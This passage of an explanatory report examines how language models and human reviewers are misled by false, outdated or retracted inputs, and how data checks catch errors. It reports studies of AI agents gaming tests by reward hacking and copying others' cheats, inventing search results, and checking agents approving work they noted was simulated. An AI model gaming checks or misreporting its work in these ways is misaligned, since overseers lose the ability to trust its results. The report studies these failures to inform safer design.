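One false sentence was enough to determine nearly every answer, unless the instructions gave a reason to doubt it. Models changed their answers less often when the facts were well known. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95% of the most obscure subjects and 72% of the most popular ones.

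Following the document is more reasonable than the table suggests. GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so it would do better on these questions by following every document than by ignoring them all if more than 62% of the documents were correct. Telling a model to use its own knowledge protects it against false documents but may also lead it to reject true ones. The experiment couldn't test for this because every document in it was false.

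### Outdated documents

An outdated medical guideline is a more realistic test than a made-up sentence. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms where the correct answer had changed. They took only the questions that a model answered correctly by itself, and measured how many of those answers became wrong when the model was given one outdated document.

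GPT-5.5 followed the outdated document in 74 of 83 medical answers, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform rules. But the main version of the test labeled that document "most current" and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge. The GPT-5.5 results probably come from this version, so they partly measure whether the model follows a bad instruction.

In other experiments, two small open models abandoned 30% and 37% of their correct answers after seeing a medical document with only its year in the heading. Adding an instruction to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. Developers have good reason to give this instruction, because it makes a model accept new information. The same tendency to follow a document led the open models to correct 97–100% of their previously wrong answers when the documents were current.

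Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly by itself and 98% with a current document. Suppose also that an outdated document overturns 75% of its right answers and corrects none of the wrong ones, which leaves 20% correct. If 5% of the retrieved documents are outdated, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 20% = 94.1%, so retrieval raises accuracy by about 14 percentage points. It stops helping when about 23% are outdated. But accuracy on the questions that draw an outdated document falls from 80% to 20%, which can't be seen from the overall average.

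Outdated documents still impair newer models. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave seven Gemini models the superseded edition of a guideline, and all seven did worse than with no guideline. Keeping the current edition in the collection as well only partly solves the problem. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *HoH* that outdated passages lowered the performance of older models by at least 20% even when current passages were also present.

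Dates alone rarely changed the models' answers. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, once with a question dated while the advice was valid and once with a question dated after it had been replaced. Two large open models changed their answers as required in only 6 and 7 of 50 cases. When the text also stated when the advice had stopped applying, one changed its answer in all 50 cases and the other in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved much less. Large models can evidently apply an expiry date, but a publication date doesn't provide one because much old advice is still correct, so somebody has to record that a newer document has replaced the old one.

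A model's judgement that a document is outdated may also fail to affect its answer. When asked separately, one small model labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, though it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, it still gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without a document.

### Retracted studies

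Journals retract papers for errors, fraud or other problems, but the retraction is usually a separate notice, and copies of the original text stay in circulation. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched one collection of scientific papers used to train AI and found about a third of the 38,422 retracted papers it looked for. Researchers also keep citing retracted papers. Of 400 drawn at random, 53% were cited at least once by a work published a year or more after the retraction.

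Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models without internet access on 161 well-known retracted articles. Given the titles and abstracts, they wrongly classified 82–88% of them as not retracted. False alarms were very rare, at 28 for a set of 34,070 valid articles. A "not retracted" answer is almost worthless because the models give it for most retracted papers as well as nearly all valid ones.

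Internet access helps only if the tool finds the retraction notice and uses it. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 with five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the articles. Three tools made for research did not answer all five correctly for any article. When asked for an overview of a topic, the tools included the retracted article without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers marked vague phrases such as "heavily criticized" as wrong, but they also asked directly whether each article had been retracted, which a user might not think to do.

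*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three models with one question on each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based only 1. DeepSeek's count may be low because it failed to find the papers, rather than because it recognised the retractions. ChatGPT was the best of the three at identifying which article a question came from.

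The information the tools needed was available. OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, correctly marked 392 of 397 retracted papers in the random sample.

### A little false material

The share of false documents in a collection is a poor measure of the risk they pose. Even if only one document in 100,000 is false, one of the five chunks a program retrieves for a question on that document's topic may come from it. If the collection has few other documents on the topic, the false one may be the only relevant one.

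This makes deliberate contamination possible. *DenialRAG* (2026) notes that models often follow a retrieved passage that is coherent and seems authoritative. Stronger models may better resist a passage that merely asserts a wrong answer, because they compare it more with what they learned in training. Retrieval is most useful for obscure facts, but Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that this protection is weak for them, because the model has little knowledge to compare the passage with.

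### When one agent's output is another's input

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, for example by searching, running code or sending messages. In a pipeline of four agents, the first might find guidelines, the second summarise them, the third recommend a treatment and the fourth check the recommendation. If the first agent retrieves a guideline with an outdated dose, the third may receive that dose in a fluent summary that omits the guideline's date.

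*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a recognisable error in the first agent's instructions and tracked it through several kinds of system. In chains of agents, the share that had adopted the error rose step by step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that later agents are less able to correct such an error if they run on the same model.

Estimates of how much teams increase errors depend on what the researchers measured. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams' error rates on whole tasks were about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. If a single agent gets 20% of tasks wrong, a team would get 22–26% wrong. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes much larger factors from the same research, 17.2 for agents that work separately and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. These cannot be ratios of ordinary failure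 rates unless single agents rarely fail, since even a team that failed every task would have only five times the failure rate of an agent that failed 20% of them. The smaller ratios are more useful for estimating how often the final answer is wrong. By either measure, designs that included checking limited errors better.

The best-known classification of failures comes from a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises. The study used more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and sorted failures into 14 kinds in three groups. One group covers breakdowns between agents, such as conflicting objectives, and another covers missing or inadequate checks.

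These labels describe how a run failed but not where the error began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the first harmful error in each, which typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 42% of the runs, that error was a wrong decision despite adequate information. In 26%, an agent had made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran, and in 11% it had misread or dropped an observation. In one system, a fifth of the failures began when a managing agent gave its team the wrong task.

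In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One checking agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Such cases support the advice in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) to verify evidence and preserve disagreement.

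These figures probably understate how often agents correct themselves, because Wang and colleagues studied only failures. A language model did the classifying, and people have not yet checked its judgements about the kinds of error.

### Checkers that read the same sources

In 44 of the 95 runs, agents had approved something they should not have. Some accepted an invented fact, some reached the same wrong decision from the same inputs, and some confirmed a correct solution to the wrong task. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. They did not rerun the agents with such a checker, so the figure is an informed opinion.

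A checker that reads the same documents as the first agent can check whether an answer matches them, but it has no evidence that the documents are wrong. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, half because the first agent misread a good document and half because the document was outdated. If the checker catches 90% of the misreadings and none of the outdated advice, 5.5% of answers are still wrong. A checker that consults other sources and catches 60% of both kinds of error leaves 4% wrong.

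The checker's training gives it some evidence beyond the retrieved text, but its instructions may require it to ignore that evidence. A checker told to confirm that the retrieved text supports every claim would approve an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated guideline.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work may also see whether earlier work passed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when that earlier work did not deserve to pass. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as an agent.

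Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as code that recognised the test's input, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could submit an honest program that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat and pass. In most experiments, an automatic check labelled a program "accepted" whenever it passed the visible tests.

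Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

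Agents copied a cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected, but many still copied it. In one experiment, a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated as well. The reviewer ran on the same model as those agents, so the model often cheated when its task was to pass the tests, even though it could recognise cheating very well when asked to look for it.

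Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably contribute. An accepted cheat may signal that cheating is allowed, which fits the effect of the labels. It also shows agents a method that works, which fits agents also copying rejected cheats.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and no acceptance labels. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second programming problem, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

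Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes: 39% cheated if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if its first record had been empty.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a team chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% cheated when it was labeled "accepted".

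Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. The difference between companies may not last, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The experiments are strong evidence that a wrong label can change what other agents do, but they don't show how often this happens in real use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and one model accounted for four-fifths of the agents.

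Like copied intelligence reports, copied cheats do not independently confirm one another. Searching for duplicated text might not expose them, because every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

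## Whether a human reviewer catches bad inputs

A checking agent that reads the same documents as the agent it checks can't discover that the documents are out of date. A person who approves a recommendation after rereading the record behind it has the same problem. Yet organisations often count on that person to catch whatever the software got wrong.

### What the reviewer needs

To catch an error in an input, a reviewer needs five things:

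- access to the input, since a prescriber who sees only "300 mg" can't question a weight of 150 kg;
- evidence from elsewhere, such as a second scale or the patient in the bed;
- time to consult that evidence;
- the skill to notice an unlikely value and know where to check it;
- the authority to refuse the recommendation or hold it up.

Four of the five may achieve nothing without the fifth. The nurses who verified the alteplase dose could see the weight, but the weight was wrong, and they checked the dose against it.

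Suppose a reviewer finds 80% of errors when she consults fresh evidence and none when she rereads the same record. If she consults fresh evidence in 10% of cases, picked without regard to risk, she removes 0.1 × 80% = 8% of errors and approves the other 92%. Consulting fresh evidence in twice as many cases would raise the share removed to 16%, while training that raised her detection rate from 80% to 95% would raise it only to 9.5%. If her superiors overruled half her objections, the original 8% would fall to 4%.

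A reviewer can catch many more errors by checking the cases most likely to contain them. If the 10% of cases she checks contain half of all the errors, and she catches 80% of those, she removes 40% of the total. But to choose these cases she needs some sign that an input may be wrong, such as an old date or two records that disagree. A value that is incorrect but still valid may show no such sign.

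*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises military commanders to ask how a system's data are collected, how often they are updated and what irregularities they might contain. The answers would help a reviewer decide which kinds of input to doubt, but they would not have revealed that one building in Minab had become a school.

### Flight simulators in the 1990s

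Much of the early research on automation bias used simulated flights. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

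| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The correct readings were on the same screen as the aid's messages, but only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. Psychologists call following an aid's wrong instruction an error of commission, and missing an event because the aid is silent an error of omission. The Centcom staff who felt reassured when Maven gave no warnings may have made an error of omission. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

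The aid still improved the total. The table shows a gain of about 0.13 correct responses per ordinary event and a loss of about 0.52 per event on which the aid failed. As a rough estimate, the aid would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about 20% of events, compared with 12% in the experiment. This assumes that all mistakes matter equally and that people would trust a worse aid just as much.

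Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots were reminded before the flights that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down. Some may have done so out of caution, because an airliner can fly with one engine off and ignoring a real fire would be much worse.

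In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs. They found that the pairs were as likely as the individuals to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. Adding a second person who relies on the same aid may therefore not help catch its errors.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, although careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there, so a reviewer's sincere claim that she checked the evidence is weak proof that she did.

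### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias has since become a concern in medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

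The doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages cover all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three cases with good advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among doctors who read the wrong advice, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

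An experiment with radiologists found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
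|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could have checked every suggestion against the mammograms in front of them. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The study probably overstates the danger in ordinary practice, because few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases.

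With a more accurate tool, the harm can be very small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of pathologists in which the AI made 120 wrong predictions in 5,264 observations. Under the trial's strict definition, harm from a pathologist adopting an AI error occurred in only 12 observations (0.2%). Harm still followed a tenth of the AI's errors, and the overall rate was low mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. If a scanner fault made it wrong on a fifth of slides and pathologists adopted errors at the same rate, harm would occur in 2% of observations.

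### Sources that seem to confirm the answer

Retrieval systems often cite the documents behind an answer so that a person can check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 doctors in dermatology. The doctors each answered 16 questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from a system called CORA, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

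When CORA was wrong and doctors had been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. They also accepted good advice more often when they thought a source supported it (77%, compared with 34% when they didn't). The researchers did not assign the support at random, so doctors who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been more likely to see support for it.

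Reading the sources was still worthwhile, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most doctors saw support for its answer in them and on 66% of the others. But if a cited guideline is out of date, a doctor who sees that the answer matches it may be more confident in a wrong answer than if she had not looked.

### People and AI combined

The largest summary of research on people working with AI is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their 2024 study, with AI agents finding the papers and extracting the figures. The update covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the original. Both measure performance differences in standard deviations.

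| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, +0.53 means that the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. The newer figure for this loss comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The comparison also slightly favours the single performer, because chance partly determines which measured average is higher. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, but the similar result in 2024 makes it unlikely that the agents' mistakes explain the pattern.

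Whether adding a human reviewer helps depends largely on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, the combination of the two gained 0.46 when the person was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. A hospital with very accurate software might conclude that its reviewers do more harm than good.

An AI's score on accurate case descriptions doesn't show how well it would do if a patient's weight were recorded wrongly. A reviewer who is worse at diagnosis than the software may still be the only one who can see that the patient weighs nowhere near the recorded 150 kg. She will add more if her task is to check the weight than if it is to repeat the diagnosis from the same record.

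### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also do harm when they reject correct recommendations. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images and at first disagreed with the AI in 499. They accepted its advice in 395 of these cases and rejected it in 104. Their final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted the advice and 31.7% of those where they rejected it. Professors rejected the advice about twice as often as senior residents (34% compared with 16%), but they were right in only 42% of those cases, compared with 47% for the senior residents.

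*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar result among examiners looking at Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis.

One cause is an overreaction to visible mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make an error, even though it was performing as well as expected. Suppose a clinician thinks a new system is equally likely to be a good one, right 95% of the time, or a poor one, right 70% of the time. It then gives nine right answers and one wrong one. The odds that it is the good one are

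(0.95⁹ × 0.05) / (0.7⁹ × 0.3) ≈ 2.6 to 1

She should therefore trust it more than she did at the start. But the calculation treats the errors as unrelated. If the wrong answer came from a faulty scale, the next patient's dose will probably be wrong too, and she should stop using that scale at once. Finding the cause of an error is more useful than trusting the whole system less.

When input errors are rare, a reviewer's false rejections can outnumber the errors she catches. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations rest on a bad input. A reviewer catches 12 of them but also replaces 3% of the other 980 with a worse choice, which makes 29 new errors. Her review leaves patients worse off unless an uncaught input error does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong replacement. If she instead has the patient weighed again whenever she is suspicious, the 29 false alarms lead only to 29 unnecessary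 weighings. Reviewers need the authority to reject a recommendation, but it is usually safer for them to demand better evidence than to substitute a guess.

### Staff who expect the records to be flawed

*Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (Masrani, Messier and colleagues, 2025) describes reviewers who already distrusted their data. At a large emergency shelter in Calgary, Canada, a committee meets weekly to review decisions to bar clients for dangerous conduct. A bar can last months, and in winter it can put a client's life at risk. The researchers built software to help the committee and expected its members to want summaries, such as a count of each client's past bars, but the members mostly preferred the original notes.

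There were good reasons to doubt the records. Some notes called a client "belligerent" without describing what happened. One client was barred for "Harm to Staff", but the note described only an attempt. Staff seldom recorded good behaviour, and the notes left out threats and loyalties between clients. In one stabbing, a woman had handed the attacker the knife, and the records did not show whether he would have been in danger if he had refused.

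The committee had most of what a reviewer needs. Its members could read the notes, add what they knew of the client from housing, health or security work, question the people involved, and shorten or lift the bar. Time was tighter, since they usually had about two hours for 20 to 40 cases, or three to six minutes per case, although some meetings ran longer. The new software helped by putting a client's history on one page. One member said that a severe bar on someone with a clean history now stood out, whereas before he would have assumed it was justified.

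The same staff were willing to let software assign clients to internal support programmes using check-in records alone. Less scepticism seems sensible here, because those records are simpler and a wrong assignment does less harm than a night outside. The study covered 16 staff at one shelter and did not measure whether the committee's decisions were right. Personal stories about a client can correct a bad record, but they can also let a grudge influence the decision.

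### Remedies

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. But Vaccaro and colleagues, comparing different experiments, found that AI improved people's performance more in those where it gave explanations. Both findings could be true. If explanations make people more willing to follow advice, they help when most of the advice is good. An explanation helps a reviewer catch a bad input mainly if it shows the input. For example, a prescriber can question the numbers in "2 mg × 150 kg" but has nothing specific to question in "based on the patient's characteristics".

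People may rely less on wrong advice if they commit to their own answer before seeing the advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a face-matching study, calls the evidence for this preliminary. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, yet they gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Answering first also can't expose a bad input if the reviewer bases her own answer on the same record.

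**Confidence displays.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI received ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, with deliberate errors in the advice on three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), the most encouraging result for any of these remedies. But because the errors were in the advice, the three models could compare it with a correct description of the patient. If the description had been wrong, all three would have been given the same wrong facts, and the light might well have been green even when the advice was wrong.

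**Training.** Skitka and colleagues found that teaching students about automation bias reduced their errors of commission in the flight simulator, but not their errors of omission. A plausible reason is that trained people know to check an instruction when they get one, but have no cue to check when they don't. The doctors in Pakistan were misled despite 20 hours of training, though without an untrained comparison group, we can't tell how much the training helped. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. The same confidence can also lead people to reject good advice, as with the ear-disease professors.

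Slower procedures help to the extent that reviewers spend the extra time on fresh evidence. The doctors in Pakistan averaged twelve and a half minutes per case and were still misled, so haste can't be the whole explanation. The reviewer in the example, who consults fresh evidence in 10% of cases, would catch no more errors if she spent twice as long rereading records. She might catch twice as many if she used the extra time for bedside checks.

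### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Many rules on automated decisions require human oversight. Critics argue that this can legitimise a faulty system. If people can't provide the required oversight, their approval makes unverified results look verified. An agency that could not defend the software on its record can point to the person who signs off each decision, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

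Suppose an agency will accept at most 20 wrong decisions per 1,000, and its software makes 50. The agency expects reviewers to catch 80% of them, leaving 10, so it uses the software. If the reviewers actually catch 8%, 46 remain. Without the reviewers, the agency would have had to fix the software or not use it, so expecting them to catch the errors has made things worse. The repeated reviews of the Minab entry may have had a similar effect.

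*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review, overstates the problem when it calls human overseers "cognitively incapable" of reliably correcting AI errors. It cites experiments by Green and Chen in which people could not judge an algorithm's accuracy well or adjust their reliance to it. But the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study could partly tell good advice from bad. When they disagreed with CORA and one of the two was right, they switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time if CORA was right and abandoned their own 35% of the time if CORA was wrong.

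Defenders of oversight reply that well-designed review works, and some evidence supports them. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work, although these experiments may have differed in other ways too. The false missile alarm of 1979 is a stronger example, because staff could see sensor data that the false display left out. Petrov had much less information, and a safety rule should not depend on the reviewer being someone like him.

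The critics are right about reviewers who see only the system's own record, have a few minutes and can do little except approve. Their argument is much weaker against reviewers who collect their own evidence and can stop a decision. An agency can find out which kind of reviewers it has by planting known errors in test cases, as the flight-simulator researchers did, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 4 out of 50, the agency should judge the software almost as if nobody were reviewing it.

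## Automatic checks on inputs

Software can check every input record before a reviewer sees the recommendation, which people rarely have time to do. Like people, it finds only the errors that conflict with other information. The main methods differ in where that information comes from.

| Method | What goes in | What it computes | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range and format rules | One value | Whether the value fits set limits or a pattern | Impossible values and misspelt codes | Wrong values that are valid |
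| Expiry date | The date of the last observation and the usual rate of change | The chance that the record still holds | Old records | Recent changes |
| Comparison | The value and another source | Whether the two agree | Errors in only one of them | Errors in both |
| Shift detection | A batch of values and a reference batch | The distance between their distributions | Faults that affect many records | A few wrong records |
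| Provenance record | The origin of the data and later changes | Whether anyone has altered or replaced the source | Replaced or altered data | A source that was always wrong |
| Declining to recommend | The inputs for one case | Whether they are good enough to use | Missing, unreadable or contradictory inputs | Clear, consistent inputs that are false |

A majority vote among sensors is one form of comparison.

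### Limits on single values

*Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* counted a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) as plausible if it lay between 12 and 70. Among diabetes patients in Florida, 99.91% of values passed. But if someone entered 150 kg for a patient who weighs 68 kg and is 1.70 m tall, the index would be 150/1.70² = 52, which also passes. A pass rate near 100% therefore means that few values are absurd, but many could still be wrong.

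The children's hospital in *Using a computerized provider order entry system* set tighter limits. Its software warns when a child's weight is below the 3rd or above the 97th percentile on a growth curve. By definition, about 6% of the children the curve describes fall outside those limits, so the rule also flags correct weights. Another rule warns when a new weight differs from the last one by about 10%. This is a much better way to catch pounds entered as kilograms, because a child's previous weight is a better guide than other children's weights. But it can't check a first entry, and if that entry was wrong, the warning appears when someone corrects it.

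A check that compares a person's measurements with each other is more reliable when there are more of them. *A framework for conducting GWAS using repeated measures data*, a genetic study of childhood body mass index, used a program that compares each height or weight with an average of the same child's other values. The program flags probable unit errors. It also flags identical values that recur over time, because they suggest that someone copied an old measurement forward. The study discarded between 4.2% and 16% of the measurements, depending on the group of children. A study can tolerate losing some correct values this way, but a hospital that rejects a child's weight has to weigh the child again.

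### Scoring a whole table

International standards define most data-quality measures as a ratio, as Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, explain:

X = A/B

Each score is A/B, where B is the number of items a requirement applies to and A is the number that meet it. Suppose a ward has 200 weight fields, of which 10 are blank and one holds an impossible value. Completeness is 190/200 = 0.95. The range score leaves out blanks, so it is 189/190 = 0.995. Deleting the impossible value would raise the range score to 1 but lower completeness to 0.945, so someone who looked only at the range score would think the data had improved. If 12 of the other weights were in pounds but within the limits, neither score would change.

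The standards do not specify how to decide which values count as accurate. Jung and colleagues wrote software that learns this from clean data, and in October 2026 they reported experiments in which they injected known errors. They split 1,000 rows of hospital data into five parts, trained the software on four, and corrupted the fifth. The table below shows how much several scores changed when half the values in the affected columns were wrong. A dash means the measure did not apply.

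| Measure | Missing | Typing error | Value swapped for another in its column | Extreme value | Wrong unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields filled in | −0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers within the usual range | 0 | – | – | −0.35 | 0 |
| Values that occur in the clean data | 0 | −0.49 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.42 |
| Agreement between fields in a row | 0 | −0.51 | −0.89 | – | – |
| Similarity to the usual distribution | −0.04 | −0.37 | −0.14 | −0.28 | −0.38 |
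| A language model's judgement of each value | −0.01 | −0.48 | −0.57 | −0.52 | −0.47 |

The range check missed the wrong units because the numbers were still within the usual range after the researchers divided them by 100. The list of valid values missed swaps because every swapped value was on it. The language model responded to every kind of error except missing values, but the researchers estimated that it would need about two weeks to score a table of 41 million taxi trips. Each of the other measures took less than two minutes.

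Jung and colleagues did not inject stale records. A stale value is most like a swapped one, because it is valid but no longer belongs in its row. Agreement between fields was the best measure for finding swaps, because a swapped value contradicts the rest of its row. This measure would find a stale value only if someone had updated the neighbouring fields. If the whole row dates from the same year, its fields will still agree.

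Rules learned from data can also be wrong if the supposedly clean data contains errors or lacks some correct values. The software will add the errors to its list of valid values and reject correct values that are missing from the list.

Serious damage can also have little effect on an average. In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted data for a model that predicts which patients will fall. When half the values were wrong, the model's area under the curve dropped from 0.88 to 0.78, but the valid-value score dropped by only 0.025. Most of the 36 damaged columns had only missing values, which that score ignores.

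### Expiry dates

An expiry date should depend on how quickly a fact goes out of date. *Chronofy* (2026), a design for language models that retrieve documents, uses this formula:

V = q × e^(−β × age)

V is the record's validity, q is the reliability of its source on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is the rate at which that kind of fact changes. At the earlier illustrative rate of 1% of sites a year (β = 0.01), and with a fully reliable source, an entry's validity falls to 0.9 after about ten and a half years, so an organisation that requires at least 0.9 would let the entry expire then. For a newborn's weight, β might be 0.05 per day, and the record would expire after two days. When validity is too low, the system is designed to request new data instead of giving an answer.

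A record's age has to be measured from when someone last observed the fact. If it is measured from the last save, a clerk who opens an old entry and saves it unchanged will make it look new. Even with the right date, the formula gives the same validity to every record of the same kind, age and source, although the facts may have changed for only a few of them.

Dates can also help software choose between versions of a fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A program that chose the statement most similar to the question picked the current version 46% of the time. Choosing the later of the two most similar statements raised this to 93%. This method requires trustworthy dates and worked less well for facts that had changed often. It also left the old statement in the material given to a language model, and one of the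 two models tested then answered less accurately than before. Deleting the old version would prevent this, but the program must first recognise that both statements are about the same fact.

### Comparing records from different sources

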